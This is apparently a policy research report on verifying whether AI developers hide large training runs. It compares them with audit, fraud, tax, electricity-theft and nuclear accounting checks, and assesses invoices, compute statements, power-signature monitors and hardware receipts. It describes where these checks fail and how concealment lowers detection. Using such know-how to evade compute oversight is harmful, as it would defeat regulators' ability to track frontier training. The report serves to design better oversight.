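One way to judge an audit procedure is by how often it gives the first sign of an error. *Identifying Audit Adjustments with Attention-Directing Procedures* (Wright and Ashton, 1989) did this for 186 audits by one large accounting firm, whose staff had proposed 368 corrections. The first sign of about half the errors came from three inexpensive procedures: questioning the client's staff, expecting earlier years' errors to recur, and analytical review. *Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology* (Austen, Eilifsen and Messier, 2003) surveyed six Norwegian firms about the largest misstatements in 58 audits of accounts for 1997.

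| First sign of the misstatement | Wright and Ashton | Austen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations from earlier years | 21.5% | 6.9% |
| Analytical procedures | 15.5% | 7.8% |
| Questions to the client's staff | 13.3% | 14.2% |
| **All three** | **50.3%** | **28.9%** |
| Tests of individual records | 47.5% | 61.9% |

Most of the 50% in the earlier study therefore came from the other two procedures. In Norway, analytical procedures gave the first sign of only 17 of 218 misstatements (7.8%). The fall from 15.5% was not statistically significant by itself, but the fall in the total for all three procedures was. Austen and colleagues think auditors had come to find detailed tests more effective or efficient than relying on their clients' computer controls.

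Auditors give higher figures. Swan's doctoral thesis, *The Auditor's Application of Analytical Procedures* (2001), reports that they have claimed since 1982 that these procedures first identify more than 40% of all errors. But auditors also spend 30% to 40% of audit time on them, so even by the auditors' own figures, the share of errors found is roughly in proportion to the time spent.

These percentages are not detection rates, because nobody knows how many errors the auditors missed. Caster, Massey and Wright (2000) point out in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* that such studies mainly use errors that auditors have already found and recorded.

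Simulations avoid this problem because the researcher plants the errors and knows where they are. In *An Investigation of the Use of Preliminary Analytical Review to Provide Substantive Audit Evidence*, Loebbecke and Steinbart (1987) simulated simple comparisons of annual figures and concluded that they were probably too unreliable in most cases to justify fewer detailed tests. Analytical review might be good at detecting errors, but it did not reliably show that accounts were free of them. Swan ran 11 further experiments, several with data modelled on British government agencies, and found that some procedures often gave false signals. In *The Ability of Analytic Review Procedures to Signal Transaction Errors*, Law and Willett found through simulations that the procedures performed worse with noisier data, though a more detailed model of how the data arose seemed to compensate.

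A regulator should therefore be wary of treating a small residual as confirmation of a developer's figure. The simulations also suggest that modeling a developer's chip use in detail could be worth the extra work.

Analytical review works best when one quantity nearly determines another. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 520* (2009), the British regulator's version of the audit standard, gives the example of payroll. If an auditor knows how many people a company employs at fixed rates of pay, even a simple calculation can predict the total wage bill very accurately. The closest equivalent at an AI developer is a single training run on a known cluster, where the number of chips, the number of days and the MFU determine the FLOP. No comparable set of figures determines how much of a whole company's computing goes to final training runs.

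### Thresholds chosen after the result

Swan also interviewed senior technical partners at the 16 largest British audit firms in the mid-1990s. Many auditors had not decided in advance how large a difference they would accept between their expectation and the company's figure, and they took the company's figure to be right if the two seemed close. Some accepted management's explanations without checking them. One firm had calculated that a test needed a sample of 300 items, decided this was too much work, and allowed its auditors to check 30.

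Poor records made such habits hard to detect. The Joint Monitoring Unit, which inspected British auditors at the time, complained about their documentation. Two American firms told Swan that their lawyers had advised them to write down as little as possible, so that opposing lawyers would have less to use against them. Inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, have since criticised firms for similar weaknesses, including expectations too imprecise to reveal a material error.

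*Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* reports an experiment in which some auditors had to assess the weaknesses of a comparison based on aggregate figures before they calculated its result. They gave the comparison less weight than auditors who received no such prompt. The prompt made no difference to graduate students, which suggests that it works only for people who already know what makes an expectation precise.

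A regulator could easily copy this by writing down the error ranges for the fleet, the MFU and the research share, along with the investigation threshold, before opening a developer's report. It would still need staff who understand large computing clusters well enough to choose sensible ranges.

### Physical measures at fraudulent companies

The closest precedent for checking a reported figure against a chip count comes from research on accounting fraud. Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman (2009), in *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk*, studied companies that the SEC had charged with fraudulently reporting revenue in at least one annual filing. Students on auditing courses matched each company with a competitor that had not committed fraud and collected measures of physical capacity, such as the number of shops or the amount of warehouse space.

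For each company, they compared growth from the year before the fraud to its first year:

gap = revenue growth − growth in the physical measure

For example, if revenue grew by 25% and floor space by 5%, the gap between the two growth rates was 20 percentage points. A company can invent sales without building anything, so fraud should widen the gap.

Brazel and colleagues compared revenue growth with growth in capacity at 50 fraudulent and 50 honest companies, and with growth in the number of employees at 110 of each. Revenue growth differed from employee growth by about 4% at the honest companies and 20% at the fraudulent ones, according to *Failing The Sniff Test*, an NC State press release about the study. The gap between revenue growth and capacity growth still helped to distinguish the two groups after the researchers allowed for other known signs of fraud.

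This is good evidence that fraud shows up in physical measures, but it doesn't show how many honest companies a regulator would flag. The 4% and 20% are group averages, and individual companies in the two groups may overlap. Half the companies in the sample were fraudulent, a far larger share than a regulator would see in practice. The only frauds in the sample are also ones that the SEC discovered.

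The physical measures came from the same filings as the revenue, so the comparison worked because the companies had not falsified both consistently. They may have had little reason to. In 2015 Brazel estimated in the Journal of Accountancy that about half of auditors used such measures. Brazel and Schmidt (2019), in *Do Auditors and Audit Committees Lower Fraud Risk by Constraining Inconsistencies*, cite earlier research suggesting that auditors are, on average, not good at spotting the inconsistencies. A company that expects the check might take more care to make its false figures agree. AI developers would find this harder when they rent their chips, because their suppliers keep separate records.

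NC State's *Study IDs Best ‘Red Flags’ Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* summarises a later study by Brazel, Keith Jones and Qiyang Lian, which compared benchmarks using 429 fraud cases that the SEC documented between 1994 and 2014. In a survey of 30 auditors, the two most common benchmarks were the company's previous figures and relationships within its current accounts. Neither was a good indicator of fraud, and in some years they didn't work at all. Physical measures did better, and the best benchmark was the growth of the company's industry.

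A developer's own past shares are probably the best available guide to its ordinary use of compute, but benchmarks of this kind did badly at detecting fraud. Industry figures would be harder for one company to distort, but even rough estimates for final training runs exist for only three developers.

The gap that arises without misreporting is also much larger in AI. OpenAI's estimated fleet grew by about 350% during 2025, while GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Comparing fleet growth with growth in the training compute of its main models would therefore show a gap of more than 350 percentage points, over 17 times the average gap for employee numbers at the fraudulent companies. OpenAI's move towards post-training explains the decrease in training compute without any misreporting. Chips and final training runs do not grow together as closely as revenue and physical measures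 did at the honest companies in the fraud study.

### Steel output from electricity bills

An AI developer trying to stay below a reporting threshold is more like a tax evader than a company that overstates its revenue, because both the developer and the tax evader want to look smaller than they are. A tax inspector who suspects that a pizzeria hides some of its sales can use the amount of flour it bought to estimate how many pizzas it made.

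Indian officials applied this reasoning to steel. India's central excise duty was a tax on manufactured goods, so a factory could avoid it by leaving some of its output off the books. Many small producers melt scrap in electric induction furnaces, and the power company's bills provided a record that the producers did not control:

inferred output = electricity used ÷ electricity needed per tonne

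In *R.A. Castings*, a leading case on the method, officials inferred the company's output from its electricity use, assuming 1,046 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per tonne, a figure from a technical report. They treated any output above what the company had declared as secret sales. The tax tribunal rejected the resulting tax demand, partly because other sources gave figures ranging from 555 to 1,800 kWh per tonne.

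The choice matters a great deal. Suppose a factory used 10 million kWh in a year and declared 7,000 tonnes of steel:

| Electricity needed per tonne | Inferred output | Apparent hidden output |
|---|---|---|
| 555 kWh | 18,000 tonnes | 11,000 tonnes |
| 1,046 kWh | 9,600 tonnes | 2,600 tonnes |
| 1,800 kWh | 5,600 tonnes | −1,400 tonnes |

With the highest figure, the factory would appear to have declared steel that it couldn't have made.

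The tribunal also objected that officials had not measured consumption at the company's own furnace. Officials had found none of the other traces that large secret sales would leave, such as extra scrap purchases, lorries to carry the steel, or payments from buyers. The Allahabad High Court upheld the decision, and the Supreme Court let it stand.

In *Triveni Rubber & Plastics*, India's Supreme Court accepted an estimate of a manufacturer's output based on its electricity use. Since the later *R.A. Castings* case, tribunals have tended to treat high electricity use as a reason for suspicion, but to want other evidence, such as private sales records, before they uphold a tax demand.

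MFU plays the same role in checking AI developers as electricity per tonne does in checking steelmakers. The highest published figure for steel is about three times the lowest. MFU varies somewhat less than that in pre-training, from 15% to 35%, but far more in reinforcement learning, from 1% to 20%. A developer could fairly object to an assumed MFU, and the reviewer's best response would be to measure it on some typical jobs on the developer's own cluster.

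An induction furnace does little except melt metal, so the steel inspectors could assume that more electricity usually meant more steel. An AI developer's chips have many uses, so even an exact MFU would not show how much of their computing went to training.

### Stolen electricity in British Columbia

Electricity companies have had more success with a similar calculation. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes how BC Hydro, the main electricity company in British Columbia, dealt with illegal cannabis growers, who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s.

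BC Hydro compared the electricity that entered a feeder, a line from a local substation to its customers, with the readings on the customers' meters:

electricity entering the feeder = metered use + losses + theft

BC Hydro combined readings from about 9,000 new and existing devices to estimate where the missing power was going. Parshall uses police seizure data to estimate that each site drew 20 to 40 kW, and that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak. These estimates are consistent with the total theft of 850 GWh a year, which averages about 24 kW per site. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80%, to less than 170 GWh a year.

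The equation for electricity theft has the same form as the one for an AI developer's residual, but BC Hydro could measure almost everything except the theft. Physics also limits the losses on a power grid, which are usually a few percent. The company had a meter on each household, so it didn't need to know how much electricity a normal one should use.

Subtracting readings between meters at different levels also removes much of the background noise. Parshall gives the example of a 26 kW load, roughly what 16 H100s draw with their servers and cooling. At a substation meter carrying about 1 MW, ordinary equipment changes the load by 30 to 53 kW in the daytime, so another 26 kW is easy to miss. On the California Institute of Technology campus, subtracting the readings of downstream meters reduced the noise to between 3.6 and 5.3 kW, which made the same load five to seven times the noise, even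 during the day.

Two meters on that campus, one on each side of a transformer, agreed to within about 0.02% of the load, 25 times better than their rated accuracy. Comparing two readings can be much more precise than either reading alone if their errors stay constant.

Some utilities can detect suspicious electricity use from a customer's own meter alone. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers whose average load exceeded 3.8 kW, compared with about 1.2 kW for a typical American household. Malaysia's TNB detected 5,133 thefts through smart meters between 2021 and 2025. A fixed limit like Sacramento's is useful because most homes use similar amounts of electricity, whereas AI developers differ enormously in size and in how they divide their compute.

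A cloud company's billing record resembles the meter at the top of the feeder, because an outside party records how many accelerator-hours the developer received. The developer's job logs resemble the customer meters, except that the party being checked keeps them. Using grid data to find undeclared clusters, as Parshall proposes, could help complete the list of chips, but it would not show how a declared cluster divided its time between training and other work.

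### Plutonium that the books can't explain

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. At plants that process uranium or plutonium in bulk, its inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

**MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a plant begins the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and has 320 kg left. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg. Someone may have stolen the material, but it may also be stuck in pipes or mixed with waste, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. Even if nothing is missing, the MUF is rarely zero.

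Inspectors therefore compare the MUF with its standard error, σ, which combines the errors in all four terms. With the error rates used earlier for OpenAI's detection limit, they would investigate any MUF above 1.65σ and could reliably detect a loss of about 3.3σ.

The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. At reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% of the plutonium passing through. At a small plant that handles 80 kg a year, the standard error is 0.8 kg and inspectors can reliably detect a loss of 2.6 kg. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, the standard error is 80 kg and the detectable loss is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kg there with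 the same confidence, inspectors would need a standard error of about 0.03%.

The comparison below treats the noise in the campus electricity readings as a standard error. The OpenAI figures are the detection limits calculated earlier for the company's 2025 fleet.

| Check | Amount that matters | Reliably detectable amount | Detectable ÷ amount that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small plutonium plant, one year | 8 kg | 2.6 kg | 0.3 |
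| Campus electricity balance | 26 kW | 12–17 kW | 0.5–0.7 |
| OpenAI, exact hours for the total, inference and reported runs | 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 10 |
| Large plutonium plant, one year | 8 kg | 264 kg | 33 |
| OpenAI, public estimates only | 10^26 FLOP | 5.8 × 10^27 FLOP | 58 |

With public estimates, the check on OpenAI is somewhat worse at detecting a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP than an annual balance at a large plutonium plant is at detecting 8 kg of missing plutonium. The run would take up about 1% of OpenAI's capacity, whereas 8 kg is only 0.1% of the plant's plutonium, but the nuclear measurements are accurate enough to more than offset this difference. In both fields, the same relative error can hide a larger amount as the total grows, so the checks are less sensitive at the large plutonium plant and OpenAI than at the smaller plant and MiniMax.

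Nuclear inspectors respond to this limit by drawing up balances more often. A monthly balance at the large plant would cover about 670 kg. If the standard error were still 1% of that, the detectable loss would fall to 22 kg. The real limit would be higher because of errors in measuring the stock at the start and end of each month. Inspectors also use cameras and seals to check that nobody has moved material without declaring it, and take samples for independent analysis.

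Inspectors can also investigate a discrepancy inside the plant. By 1994, the books at a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, included about 70 kg of plutonium that had built up as residue inside the equipment. This was almost nine significant quantities, and inspectors could not measure it accurately in place. The operator recovered most of it by dismantling and cleaning equipment.

At the THORP reprocessing plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing about 160 kg of plutonium, onto the floor of a sealed cell. The leak went unnoticed for months. In April 2005, after the plant's accounts had shown a discrepancy, staff inspected the cell with a camera and found the liquid. The missing plutonium amounted to 20 "significant quantities" of 8 kg each, but nobody had stolen it.

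If a plutonium plant's measurements don't match, the operator can stop work, clean the equipment and measure again, because the plutonium that went in has to be somewhere. Computation leaves no material to measure, so a reviewer of an AI developer could recount the chips a year later but could establish what they had been doing only if someone kept a record at the time.

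## What further records would make the check stronger?

The easiest improvement would be to collect records that developers and their suppliers already keep of what chips are doing. For a stronger check, outsiders would test the developer's own account of its work. The strongest checks need equipment that nobody has built yet. The table ranks the additions, starting with those that require the least from the developer.

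| Addition | What the developer provides | Error it removes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices in accelerator-hours | Its bills | Wrong hourly price or average fleet size | Now |
| Itemised compute statement | Chip use by project and quarter | Guesses about research and inference, wrong periods, different definitions of training | Now |
| Auditor's sign-off on both | Access to logs and staff | Missing suppliers, careless or false entries | Now, with trained auditors |
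| Power meters at each site | Access to the power supply | Periods of training missing from the statement | Coarse metering now, recognising training later |
| Limits on connections between inference chips | Some freedom in how it builds clusters | Doubt about whether those chips joined a large training run | Mostly existing equipment |
| Full compute accounting | Code and data, through secure tests | Work declared under a false label | Years of research |

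### Invoices, statements and an auditor

Invoices are the easiest records for a developer to provide because it already receives them and its suppliers hold copies. For OpenAI in 2025, knowing the exact total hours would roughly halve the combined error in the residual.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a similar approach for US export controls. Cloud providers would calculate the FLOP each customer used, compare it with the accelerator-hours billed, and report twice a year to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors. Avellar and Grunewald think this could start within about a year. They rate it as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and warn that companies could falsify the documents. Providers would also need to share information about customers who use more than one provider.

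If a provider can't measure utilisation, the proposal lets it estimate FLOP from the billed hours and a default utilisation. Comparing that estimate with the billed hours would be circular, because the estimate is calculated from them. The billed hours are more useful for checking an AI developer than a FLOP figure derived from them.

An itemised compute statement would require more disclosure, because it would show outsiders what the developer uses its chips for. It would follow the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues recommend, but cover the whole company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists suitable categories: pre-training, mid-training (a stage between pre-training and post-training), post-training, evaluation, experiments, inference inside the company and inference for customers. It rates the feasibility as moderate to high, since companies probably track their compute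 closely to control costs and plan large runs. The main difficulty is sorting the work into categories.

The statement would replace the reviewer's guess about how much research is normal, which is the weakest number in the calculation. Each run would appear in the quarter when it used the chips. Synthetic data and abandoned runs would have their own lines, whether or not the law counts them as training.

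The hypothetical developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 219 million accelerator-hours in a quarter. Suppose its suppliers' invoices confirm that total, and the lines of its statement, including idle time, add up to 214 million. The unexplained 5 million hours are too few for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 8 million at an MFU of 35%. But the developer would need good logs. If they missed 6% of the hours, as in the month-long project run with AI agents, 13 million would be unexplained, which is enough for such a run.

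The inference lines can also be compared with providers' token records. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), all four providers it covers count the tokens in each request, bill for them and keep the record. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and processes 150 trillion tokens in a quarter, it needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 84 million H100-hours at 10% utilisation. A developer that declared 170 million hours for this work would have to show that its utilisation was only 5%. Utilisation that low is possible, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't depend on revenue or profit margins.

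Both records could still be false. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that says 80% of its data centre's computing goes to inference and 20% to training, when the whole site is being used for one large training run. Standard accounting might not catch this. An auditor who had to sign off the statement could look for the token records that so much inference should have produced, and ask every supplier to confirm the hours it supplied.

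The auditor could then sample the work itself. It would be better to pick random accelerator-hours than random jobs, because a large training run may be one job among thousands. Financial auditors do much the same when they sample invoices by value. If a hidden run takes a share p of all hours, the chance that at least one of n picks lands on it is

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken about 1% of OpenAI's chip-hours in 2025, so an auditor who checked 300 chip-hours at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one from that run. Subtracting reported compute from public estimates of the total could reliably detect only runs at least 58 times as large. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 chip-hours to have the same 95% chance.

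The auditor should choose which hours to check from the suppliers' invoices and then ask for the matching log entries, because a sample drawn from the developer's logs could never include an hour that the logs leave out. Even if the sample includes part of a hidden run, the auditor might not recognise it, since the developer may have labelled it as experiments. The auditor would therefore need people who can read a job's settings and compare them with the models the job saved.

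### Accounting for nearly all of the capacity

Full compute accounting, in which verified uses must add up to nearly all of a developer's capacity, grew out of a narrower idea. In March 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* used the term for estimates of a cloud customer's compute. A provider could base these estimates on the hardware it had allocated or on measurements such as chip activity and power consumption. Baker and colleagues note that papers from 2020 and 2022 had already used the term similarly.

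In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart extended it to the hours left over after verification. They credited the approach to a report that Baker and colleagues had not yet published.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) gave Baker and colleagues the same credit and suggested hardware that could supply the evidence. A secure processor beside each AI chip would issue a "receipt" for the chip's work. If three chips contributed to a model, their processors could combine the receipts into one total, or certify only that the total was below a limit. They could also certify that a chip had been idle. The developer could then prove that its declared work used all of its capacity without revealing what the work was.

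Baker and colleagues published their own report in July 2025. It gives most attention to sensors outside the chips, which owners could add to existing data centres. Monitoring inside the chips depends on tamper-resistant components and trusted software that did not yet exist in November 2026, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

How close to 100% the total must come depends on the size of the fleet and of the run that the verifier wants to rule out:

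**share to account for = 1 − (hours needed for the run ÷ capacity in hours)**

The shares below assume H100s training with 16-bit numbers at 50% MFU, because a hidden run might be efficient. MiniMax's hours are what its research bill would buy at $2 an hour.

| Developer | Capacity over a year | To rule out 10^25 FLOP | To rule out 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 70 million hours | 92% | 20% |
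| Hypothetical developer | 876 million hours | 99.4% | 93.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 7.88 billion hours | 99.93% | 99.3% |

A company like MiniMax could meet California's threshold by proving what a fifth of its chips were used for, while OpenAI would have to account for 99.3% of its chip-hours.

### Baker's three options

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare declared work with capacity. All three require the verifier to confirm that the declared work took place, for example by rerunning parts of it on a cluster that both sides trust.

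In Option A, the verifier counts the hours when chips were active, perhaps with electricity meters on the equipment that feeds each server. It then converts the declared FLOP into hours by assuming a high MFU, so that an efficient developer has no spare hours for hidden work.

The high assumption causes trouble for honest developers whose training is inefficient:

share of hours explained = true MFU ÷ assumed MFU

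With an assumed MFU of 50%, the results are:

| True MFU | Hours explained | Unexplained hours, in repeats of the declared work at 50% MFU |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 35% | 70% | 0.4 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 14% | 28% | 2.6 |

The last two rows match the average that Pedersen and colleagues found for one research group and the figure for its largest jobs. A developer with similar figures could report every job truthfully and still appear to have enough spare chip time to run them all again.

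In a large fleet, an MFU even slightly below the assumed value leaves many chip-hours unexplained. In the OpenAI example, research and training took 3.94 billion chip-hours. If their true MFU was 45% and a verifier assumed 50%, 394 million of those hours would be unexplained, seven times as many as an efficient run of 10^26 FLOP needs. Experiments usually have an MFU much lower than 45%.

Using a realistic MFU and giving developers technical help would reduce the gap, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such help would transfer technology between rival states. Using a separate MFU for each kind of work would also help, but the verifier would first have to confirm which kind each chip was doing.

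In Option B, the verifier uses the chips' power consumption and energy efficiency to estimate how many operations they executed. It compares this estimate with the declared operations multiplied by an agreed, capped ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP. The ratio allows for operations that the chips repeat to save memory.

If the agreed ratio is 1.1, a developer that repeats only the steps that need little arithmetic stays within it, because this adds about 3% to the operations. A developer that repeats the whole forward pass executes 1.33 operations for each one it declares, so it can't explain about 17% of the operations it executes and would have to change how it trains. The strictest rule, which allows no repeated operations, would make training substantially less efficient. Inference normally involves no such repetition, so option B suits it better.

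Inferring operations from power is harder because the energy used per operation depends on the number format, the clock speed, the temperature and how much data the chip moves. In tests on Nvidia A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to the machine's whole declared capacity. Re-running the declared work and adding other restrictions reduced the amount of work that could be hidden to about 6%.

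*Option C: physical signatures.* The verifier again counts chip-hours, but accepts an hour only if the chip's power use or data traffic matches the pattern expected for the declared work. The verifier finds that pattern by running the same work on similar chips or by modelling it. This method doesn't require assuming an MFU, so an inefficient developer is credited with the hours it actually used.

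*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* is an early test of this idea. When run as a continuous monitor, its detector caught all 188 test episodes of prohibited training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the test used one H200 chip and a model with 168 million parameters. When the reference recording left out idle time, the monitor flagged almost all idle time as suspicious. A real developer often starts new kinds of experiments, so someone would have to keep adding them to the reference recording.

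Option C can also support option A, because the chips' power use may show that a developer has found a way to train more efficiently than the verifier assumed. In training, the strictest versions of options A and B don't combine well, because option A assumes the highest efficiency and option B assumes that the chips repeat nothing.

### Recognising training from a site's power use

Because sensors on individual chips are intrusive, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter on a facility's power supply could reveal. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Their combined power use rises and falls with this cycle. Inference handles a changing mix of requests, so its power use has no such regular rhythm.

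The rhythm is not perfectly steady, because a hot or faulty chip can slow the whole run. A simple test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of simulated runs when the pace was constant, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. When the operator concealed nothing, this method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Deliberate concealment lowers the detection rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

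A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1% error rate would cause about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from many recordings, and their test raised false alarms on only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

All these results come from simulated data. The model of training draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with real power readings. In the simulated data centre, the main job accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. Power readings might be harder to interpret at a real site that divides its chips among many medium-sized jobs.

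The method detects a regular cycle, but some servers that only process prompts, or that evaluate a model on a large batch of questions, could produce a similar pattern. If a developer is allowed to do some training, an alarm also doesn't show which run caused it or how large that run was.

In an analytical review, the meter would be most useful for finding when training runs took place. Suppose it showed steady training for 60 days at a site with 20,000 H100s. If all the chips took part, the run used 28.8 million chip-hours, or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at an MFU of 35%. The reviewer could then look for a matching entry in the developer's statement for that site and quarter.

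### Chips that can't join a large run

Scher and Thiergart favour another approach that would leave less to verify. The developer would divide its inference chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the far larger amounts of data that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment and then rely on security cameras, without seeing any code.

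The limits would prevent chips declared for inference from efficiently joining one large training run, whatever their declared efficiency. They might be too tight for models that produce images or video, and could be made obsolete by new training methods. The chips could still generate synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning, which some rules count towards a model's training compute, so the itemised statement would still need a line for their hours.

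### What the stronger checks would cost

Re-running a developer's work could reveal more trade secrets and private data than a list of its projects would, because it involves code, training data and sometimes users' prompts. Scher and Thiergart expect code to be among a government's most sensitive information if states come to lead AI development. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the sensors' logs on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do, and that the owner be allowed to examine a random sample of the sensors. They also suggest keeping users' data for only a few days. Storing the data costs only around 0.01% as much as running the model, so the main obstacle to keeping it is privacy.

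A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole data centre. Measuring each chip precisely could be much more expensive, because it could require thousands of devices and a new server design. The trusted cluster for re-running work would add to the cost.

Avellar and Grunewald report that the US export-control agency struggles to carry out its existing checks, and that even the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget would not fully solve the problem. They would give much of the work to private auditors, but there is no system for accrediting them yet.

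Some of the necessary technology is still missing. Baker and colleagues list open problems, including how to estimate the best achievable MFU for a given job and cluster, design suitable sensors, and make server enclosures that nobody can open unnoticed. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their secure processor is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

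### What could start now

A regulator with the legal power to request them could collect invoices, itemised statements and token records immediately. Most of the work would be agreeing on categories and training auditors. Baker and colleagues say staff interviews and whistleblower protections are also ready to use, though a loyal and well-separated team could still keep a secret.

Power meter readings could be the next record to add. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection, but notes that a meter alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The obvious next experiment is to test the power-signature method on a real cluster with many chips and an outside meter. Kimpson and colleagues plan to do this but don't yet have the equipment.

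Researchers also need to try signature matching on large models and on the irregular experiments that take up most of a developer's research time. Until they do, nobody can say whether full compute accounting could reach the 99.3% that a company of OpenAI's size would need.

The coarse comparison of reported training with total capacity would still be worth doing first, because it needs only a few totals and so takes little work and exposes few secrets. For many small developers, a complete bill is enough to rule out a run above the threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* similarly argues that billing data can show which cloud customers had enough chips for long enough to train a large model, and that this could justify a closer look.

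The screen can't clear the largest developers, so a regulator should ask them for invoices and itemised statements every quarter, even when the residual is small. The residual would still help the auditor decide which sites and months to sample most heavily.
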